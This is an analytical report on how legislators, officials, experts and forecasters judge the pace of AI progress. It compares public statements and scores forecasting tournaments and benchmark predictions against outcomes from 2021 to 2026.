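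The analyst admits that the scores are rough. AI wrote most of the code, the judgements are noisy, and spot checks found at least one minor error in a quotation. A larger problem is what the model counted as taking AGI seriously. One Republican is on the list for saying that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, a view that the typical LEAP expert shares and that does not require AGI. Another is there because of a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. The list would be shorter if it included only members who had talked about machines matching or surpassing people.

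Few of the quotations include a timeframe. Representative Brad Sherman expects an intelligence greater than ours to appear "in our lifetime". Representative Ted Lieu compared today's AI to the steam engine and said it would become a supersonic jet engine in a few years. Most of the other members talk about importance, danger or rivalry, all of which are compatible with AGI arriving in 2030 or 2060.

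The 151 silent members may still have opinions about AI. Members speak most about the work of their own committees, so someone on the agriculture committee may have firm opinions about AI and no occasion to express them. Claude may also have missed statements in local newspapers or on the radio, so 151 is an upper limit on the number who have said nothing of substance. Three of the members most concerned about safety have technical training. Lieu has a degree in computer science, Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, and Don Beyer has been studying for a master's degree in machine learning.

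### Witnesses at US hearings

Witnesses at congressional hearings have been more willing than legislators to say how close advanced AI is. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Both wanted a new agency to oversee AI, but Marcus told the senators that AGI was not close, despite what the media suggested. Two months later Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the subcommittee that within two to three years AI could help many more people carry out a biological attack. At the same hearing Yoshua Bengio, an academic who helped develop modern neural networks, said that human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away.

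In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told the subcommittee that AGI could arrive in as little as three years. TIME reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal has called the timing of AGI "the 64 billion dollar question".

In this small selection, the academics disagreed with each other more than Bengio disagreed with the company leaders. It therefore matters a great deal which academic a committee invites, and members of the majority party choose most of the witnesses.

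Academics can also overstate what their colleagues think. According to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told members of the European Parliament in February that eight out of ten top AI researchers were convinced AGI would lead to a loss of control. Surveys of researchers show nothing like this. The median respondent in Grace's survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Russell may have meant a much smaller group, but legislators could not have known that from the figure alone.

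Agency heads appear before the same committees, usually to explain a budget, a programme or a threat, and the executive branch's position on speed is easier to find in its documents. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means AI's reliability in doing what people intend. This is a position on how fast the department should adopt AI, and it is compatible with almost any forecast of how fast AI will improve.

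A hearing is good evidence of what people were willing to say in public, on a given day, to legislators who could help or hurt them. For example, Altman suggested to a Senate committee in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, and told another in May 2025 that requiring official approval before release would be disastrous. In between, a new administration had taken office and Congress had become much more interested in beating China, but nothing suggests that OpenAI had come to expect slower progress.

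Hearings reveal far less about private belief. Lying to Congress is a crime, but proving that a forecast was insincere would be very hard. A senator who tells a witness that AGI is almost here may believe it, or may be building a case for a bill. Another who asks only about deepfakes may privately expect AGI by 2030 but think voters would find the subject strange.

### Von der Leyen and the human reasoning forecast

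Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, developed the best-known forecast by a European official in two 2025 speeches. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). On 20 May, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we" thought this would happen around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

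In three months, the Commission had adopted an expectation held by some people. Von der Leyen's purpose had also changed. In May she was arguing for a budget that could respond quickly to unforeseeable events, and the sudden jump in the forecast from 2050 to 2026 illustrated the point well.

Von der Leyen's first date appears to come from surveys of researchers and her second from company leaders. The EU negotiated its current budget between 2018 and 2020. Grace's 2016 survey had estimated a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061, so "around 2050" is roughly what someone who had read such surveys would have said. "Next year" is close to what Amodei and other company leaders were saying in 2025. The researchers' forecast also moved earlier, but by 14 years between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, compared with 24 years for von der Leyen's.

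On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports that the signatories came from Europe, the UK and North America. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they argued that the Commission had relied on remarks by Altman, Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In a passage reproduced by the blogger peberanek (2025), they describe these remarks as marketing driven by profit and ideology, and say that repeating them without independent checks damages Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that they also asked the Commission to evaluate companies' claims carefully and seek impartial evidence. A week later Shrishak and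 Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, put the number of signatories at more than 200. Kris Shrishak works for the Council and signed the letter.

The signatories' complaint about sources is strong. Company leaders raise money on the promise of human-level AI, and an official who adopts their forecast should at least attribute it, as von der Leyen vaguely did in February. The signatories' case that the forecast was wrong is weaker. They contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast, and a prediction that human-level AI will take until 2050 would fail the same test.

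Events have not settled whether the forecast was right, because "approach human reasoning" has no agreed meaning. In 2026 AI resolved a decades-old problem in mathematics, and supporters could say this more than fulfilled the forecast. Critics could reply that the same systems still fail at tasks people find easy. The disagreement would have been possible to settle if the forecast had included a definition and a deadline.

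Von der Leyen has continued to describe AI progress as rapid. In June 2026, after G7 leaders met AI executives, she wrote that AI was developing exponentially and called it the most important technology of our time, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*.

### The British prime minister and the US administration

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, changed his emphasis on AI within months. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* reported that the incoming team did not see AI as a priority in itself. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since July, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,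 calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November. The next day the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced models, sent the prime minister a letter on the growing risks, from which Burnham quoted to the committee. The institute believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". It also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had come "a lot closer in recent months".

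The message became less hedged as it was repeated, much as it had in von der Leyen's two speeches. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) first reports Burnham as saying that we "could be approaching" a moment when AI development needs little or no human involvement. In a prepared quotation further down the page, the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Burnham told the committee, "We're at the tipping point", according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Someone who heard only the last version would think that the institute was much surer than it was.

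The Prime Minister's Office also describes AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". AI did overtake many survey respondents' forecasts for benchmarks and software tasks within months, but Amodei, one of the two executives Burnham had telephoned that weekend, had publicly predicted faster progress than has occurred so far.

Much of Burnham's evidence was about AI's effects. The prime minister said that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Attacks can rise because more criminals are using existing models, so a rise does not show how fast the models are improving.

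The US administration has reached a very different conclusion about what to do. President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority and, the Associated Press notes, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon to deploy the most advanced models faster and to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.

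Burnham and Trump, whom journalists tend to present as disagreeing about AI, do disagree about policy but not obviously about the pace of progress. A government that expected little from AI in the next decade would have no reason to race for it, and in June Trump's officials treated two of Anthropic's models as powerful enough to restrict. Burnham concludes from rapid progress that countries should agree on controls, while Trump concludes that the United States should develop powerful AI first. Their statements are therefore poor evidence for sorting governments by whether they think AI is moving fast.

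### Whether officials lag behind experts

People who say that regulators are behind usually treat two claims as one. The first is that laws and agencies change more slowly than AI, and the second is that officials' beliefs about AI are out of date. Nearly all of CFR's respondents agree with the first, and so do IST's, 59% of whom named the speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. But an agency can be slow even if its staff all know exactly what the latest models can do, because it needs a budget, a legal power or a vote in the legislature before it can act.

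The evidence for out-of-date beliefs is weaker. The IST respondents think that their colleagues underestimate the pace, but their own median date for AGI is much earlier than the experts'. If the comparison is fair, at least some of the officials who work on AI expect faster change than the experts do. LEAP's policy specialists made much the same forecasts as its computer scientists. The analysis of Congress offers some support for the claim, since only about twenty members seemed to take AGI seriously. But most AI researchers in the surveys do not expect AGI soon either, so a member of Congress who says nothing about it may agree with the median researcher.

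Views of AI progress probably vary widely within government. The specialists who advise ministers and committees follow AI closely, while most other officials encounter it as users, much as the public does. IST's survey reached mainly specialists, while the local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 were mostly non-specialists.

### Whether officials repeat the industry's timelines

Eryk Salvaggio, a writer and artist who studies AI, makes the opposite charge in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), arguing that policymakers have accepted the companies' belief in AGI because it offers them a simple answer to difficult problems. He relies on the 2025 survey in which most researchers doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, but that question did not ask when AGI would arrive. Grace's estimate of 2047 would have supported the title better, though it dates from 2023.

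The article's argument about definitions is stronger. Salvaggio describes how the meaning of AGI shifted in an interview between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. The term first meant a system that could do anything a person does at a computer, only better, then "extraordinarily capable" systems, then almost any cognitive task, and finally systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarks that a calculator would meet the last description. If an official and a company use "AGI" for such different things, the official can repeat the company's date while meaning something that will happen much earlier or later.

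Von der Leyen's remark is the clearest case of an official adopting an industry date. Prime Minister Burnham's is a mixed case, because he consulted company leaders but quoted a public body that tests the models itself. The IST respondents' dates do not look copied from industry. Amodei has pointed to 2026 or 2027, whereas 37% of these practitioners put their 50% date after 2032. A vocal minority rejected AGI as a useful idea, and some of them said that companies adjust its definition to attract investment.

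Similar dates would not prove copying, because officials, forecasters and company staff read the same benchmark results, and some of them would reach similar conclusions independently. To find out, researchers would have to ask officials where their date came from and whether they held it before they met the companies. IST asked its respondents for years and probabilities, but did not include these questions.

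## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

An official who relies on a timeline from company leaders or researchers should check whose earlier forecasts came true. The dates for many short-range forecasts about test scores, revenue and mathematical proofs have now passed, but outcomes accumulate slowly. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned AI forecasts from the website Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that only 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer by June 2023.

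### Steinhardt's contests on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score any AI would achieve on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. The two that became best known were MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

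Forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in the first year on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that they predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH, and the actual best was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. AI did somewhat better than forecast on a test of video understanding and somewhat worse at recognising images altered to fool it.

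When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect 50% until about 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected it even that soon. The 50.3% result came out on the date the forecasts were for, but this unlucky timing explains little of the error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, and AI reached that score in 2022.

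In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023, with the reasoning behind them, and these were much more accurate. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again missed on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

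In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and the personal forecasts first, followed by the AI experts from another tournament, then its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind. The other tournament had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt judged its forecasts against newer ones from Metaculus. The ranking is fragile because it rests on two benchmarks in one year.

A year earlier, Steinhardt had guessed that the typical machine learning researcher would do worse than the hired forecasters. His evidence was mostly informal, such as one person's remark that MATH was a pointless benchmark because AI had no hope of solving it. When experts wrote down numbers for the other tournament in 2022, with a little money at stake, they did better than the generalists. Steinhardt suggests that experts who choose to register forecasts are more likely to be right, and that they think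 harder about a formal forecast than about a casual remark. If so, large surveys of researchers, which pay the same fee for any answer, are probably more accurate than casual remarks but less accurate than registered forecasts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for comparison, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular risks, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, mostly without success. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities the two groups had given to the progress AI went on to make on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading high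 school mathematics contest.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures are presumably the probabilities forecasters gave to AI progressing at least as fast as it did. A well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many independent questions. Both groups therefore underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more.

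Steinhardt quotes one participant who had read about the first contest and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress". But in the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%. They had apparently missed Google's Minerva model, which had just raised the record to 50%. They later raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

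### What one Olympiad can show

Since the gold-level result did happen, the two groups' Brier scores on that question are

$$(0.023-1)^2\approx 0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.086-1)^2\approx 0.84$$

for the superforecasters and the domain experts respectively. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that anyone could have earned by answering 50%. The gap between them looks small, but the experts had thought the event 3.7 times as likely. A reader who previously considered the two groups equally credible on this question should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, or about 79%. That is a real shift in opinion, though well short of proof.

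Even if a forecaster's probabilities are sound, events given a 2.3% chance will happen about once in 43 tries, so a single miss could be bad luck. The other three AI results make bad luck a less likely explanation. But all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The Olympiad result also depended on that year's exam. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the exam usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 exam had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved the other five, just enough for gold. Only one other exam since 2000 had as many problems of medium difficulty or below.

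If the exam had been ordinary, AI might well have fallen one problem short of gold. The same forecasts would then have looked excellent, with scores of 0.0005 for the superforecasters and 0.007 for the experts. But the unusual exam probably brought the date forward by no more than a year, because several AI systems earned perfect marks in July 2026.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasts for 2025 came much closer. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, and Epoch AI published the results. AI Digest recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. This was the self-selected group whose typical date for human-level AI was 17 years earlier than the Expert Survey's. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less, and three-quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad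 as human extinction.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
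| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, and only the Cybench forecast missed by as much as 20 points. Some of the accuracy came from errors in opposite directions that cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from after it was about 10% too high. Some respondents also had not read the question closely, and a few predicted RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82.

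The revenue forecast was the largest miss. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling from that higher base would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even people who expected human-level AI within a few years, and who were right about the benchmarks, did not foresee how much customers would pay for AI.

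The forecasters made the opposite error about public attention. They expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem to rise about fivefold, some because they thought job losses would alarm people, but it hardly rose. This fits polls in which most Americans say AI is advancing too fast but seldom mention it when asked an open question about the country's problems.

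The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised three of them during the year. The median respondent had given a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time. Many respondents doubted that AI would give non-experts much help with such weapons, but OpenAI later judged that it could. OpenAI sets these ratings itself, so the question partly tested whether people could predict how the company would describe its models.

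### AI 2027 after its first year

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding, then AI research, and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. The project included many dated predictions so that it could check them later. Its follow-up, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario.

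The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging within categories first and then across them gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The paper rejects the direct method on the grounds that seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, a less direct sign of progress. That is reasonable, but the range of 58% to 84% is a fairer summary than any one figure.

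The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The authors expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. AI was also speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

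METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on the forecasters' original graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a corrected version of the forecast, it was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace. AI progress on this measure therefore appears behind schedule against the original graph but about on schedule against the corrected one.

When the forecasters graded the scenario again in 2026, they estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, on which AI had lagged. Their largest error was now public attention to AI, which they had expected to be much higher. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which had not happened by mid-2026.

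The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published them in advance and list every result. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent organisations compare influential models with outcomes, as happens in climate modelling and economics. A scenario that proves 25% or 35% too fast gets its dates wrong, but most forecasters in the 2022 tournament made larger errors about AI, underestimating its progress.

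### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited entries until 25 January. The questions cover the whole year, so the final results are not yet known.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the 2025 survey, made another set of forecasts in January. For each of five kinds of activity, Cotra named an easier task that AI was given about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one given about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, is Cotra's assessment of those forecasts as of mid-August.

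| Activity | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality short film: not done |
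| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |

Cotra concluded that AI was passing milestones 30 to 50% faster than expected and was furthest ahead in mathematics. By August, AI agents had proved or refuted more than a dozen open mathematical questions. Cotra counted the journal-paper milestone as met only "in spirit" because several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to publish them.

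If the original probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, four of the easier ones and one of the harder ones. By a generous count, it had completed four by mid-August. The forecasts as a whole could therefore turn out close to calibrated, even though AI completed some tasks early. Cotra used two AI models to judge whether AI had succeeded, and notes that people tend to choose milestones that are easy to specify, which are also easier for AI.

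### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP's expert panel forecast AI's progress on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

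AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem about a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in a finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the result the same day. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found in collaboration with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day.

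Under the question's rules, however, AI has not yet solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains these rules through an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. The Clay Institute must recognise the solution, which it does only after the solution has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Recognition took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only case so far. The Navier–Stokes proof cannot qualify before September 2028, so the 2027 forecast will almost certainly resolve as "no".

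The scores will therefore be misleading. The median expert's 10% for 2027 will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. If the question had been whether AI would produce a correct proof by 2027, the same forecast would have scored 0.81. The 60% forecast for 2040 will also score fairly well, at 0.16, if the Clay Institute accepts either proof by then. Yet the experts' answers imply that they put the chance of an accepted solution above 50% only from the later 2030s. Even allowing a few years for the Clay Institute's procedure, they expected AI to solve a problem many years later than it did.

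The low forecasts were only partly a mistake about AI. Some panellists gave low answers for 2027 and 2030 purely because of the two-year rule. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 for that reason, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel. Others gave reasons that turned out to be wrong. Several argued that mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, or that AI would need an entirely new architecture before it could do such work. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on the problems.

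Panellists who gave high answers often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Mayland called this the biggest influence on the forecast, and the press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. Many panellists had ignored his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. Company leaders have also made forecasts that proved too fast, so the lesson is only that a statement about work already under way, naming a particular kind of problem and a date, is more informative than a general claim that human-level AI is near.

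### AI as a forecaster

Another LEAP question was when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median forecast was 2028 among the superforecasters themselves, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. When these forecasts came out in February 2026, Good Judgment stressed that the superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on "market questions", which come from prediction websites and often concern one-off events.

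By July 2026, superforecasters no longer had a clear lead over the best AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi AI's system, the best of the three, also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions.

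The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as parity, and the panel was asked about beating the superforecasters, so the forecasts cannot yet be settled. But even the most optimistic group's forecast now looks likely to prove too late. As some panellists predicted, the comparison has a weakness, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust statistically for AI systems now answering different questions. It planned to collect new predictions in the autumn of 2026.

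### Which groups and methods did best

No group of forecasters has been reliably best. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts beat superforecasters on AI, but over all 38 questions the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

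Experts in AI and climate both expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have done better because they understood the subject, or only because they were optimistic about technology in general and AI happened to advance quickly in this period.

Members of the public did much worse than both groups. A sample of educated people scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them in about the bottom 3% of participants. That score covers all the subjects in the tournament, so it does not show how well the public forecasts AI in particular.

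Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right group of forecasters did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. It would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. The trend rule is harder to beat, and even the median forecast was no more accurate.

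The AI Digest results offer some support for extrapolating from past scores. Epoch AI suggests that respondents underestimated Cybench scores partly because they did not do this. But extrapolation can mislead when past scores include a sudden jump. Epoch AI's reviewer had thought a FrontierMath score of 75% by the end of 2025 was not unreasonable, and attributes part of the error to reading too much into the jump from o3.

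People who study AI progress full time have forecast it fairly well. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, who expect rapid progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 in the 2025 survey. Their accuracy is weak evidence for short timelines, because respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 were just as accurate as those who expected it sooner, and very slightly better on average. The AI Futures Project itself notes that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put human-level AI on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. But people who expect benchmark scores to rise quickly can still disagree about how much those scores reveal about how close human-level AI is, and a year of benchmark results cannot settle that disagreement.

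Similarly, participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction.

### Errors about capabilities, adoption and effects

In 2021 and 2022, forecasters' big errors were about AI capabilities, which they greatly underestimated. By 2025, people who followed AI closely were roughly right about benchmarks and made larger errors about what happened outside the laboratory. Some AI Digest respondents gave ranges that they were supposed to be 80% sure would contain the result. The ranges contained it about 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for company revenue and 73% for public attention.

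Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world outcomes partly because they had fewer good data to extrapolate. Revenue grew much faster than forecast, while public attention grew far more slowly. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that AI grows more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict. The revenue growth counts against the second half of his remark, since customers were evidently finding uses for AI faster than either group expected.

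In 2026, AI capabilities again surprised forecasters, most of all in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI still could not organise a wedding, which depends on dozens of other people. Such differences between tasks may matter more than the distinction between capability and adoption.

Most forecasts of adoption cannot be checked yet because their target dates have not arrived. LEAP's experts expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from about 0.3% at the end of 2024. Mayland forecast 2.2%, reasoning that companies would have to win over cities and regulators one at a time.

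## Explanations for the different perceptions

Dan Mayland and LEAP's experts answered the same question about driverless cars with the same background figures, but Mayland's forecast for 2027 was less than a third of theirs. The wording of the question cannot explain this gap. Researchers, journalists and AI companies have suggested several other causes, and more than one may affect the same person.

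| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Heavy users of the best models expect faster progress than light users | Use differs enormously, but few have measured its effect on forecasts |
| Attention | People who watch tests see faster change than people who watch prices, jobs and products | Direct |
| Forecasting method | People who extend recent trends expect faster change than people who start from past technologies | Direct, but from written reasons and one small pilot |
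| Exponential growth bias | Forecasts fall further short the further ahead they look | Mostly carried over from other fields |
| Incentives and sources | People who gain from a fast or slow story tell it, and their listeners adopt it | Some, but the effect on beliefs is largely conjecture |

### Exposure to the strongest models

Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) quotes a post by Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla, about a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability." Karpathy argued that many people base their opinion on one session with the free version of ChatGPT. Even paying for a better model would not show them all the recent progress, because the largest gains have come in technical work such as programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. People who use AI for recipes and holiday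 advice see smaller improvements.

Few people use the strongest models. In July 2026, more than 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen, were paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026). Americans used chatbots mostly to search for information. Most of those who do not use them are 50 or older, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). In November 2025, 61% of men and 49% of women told NORC that they used AI at work at least occasionally, and NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that use rises with education.

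The free and paid versions of ChatGPT differ more than many users realise. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reported in August that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's leading reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI objected that the free service had only improved. Both can be true, in which case free users would see progress, but less than subscribers would.

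Subscribers do not always use what they pay for, either. In August 2025 Sam Altman said that the share of people using reasoning models each day had just risen from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, and from under 1% to 7% among free users (reposted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* reports that the company's models do seven times as much reasoning for the typical power user as for the typical user. OpenAI has a commercial interest in describing light use as a missed opportunity.

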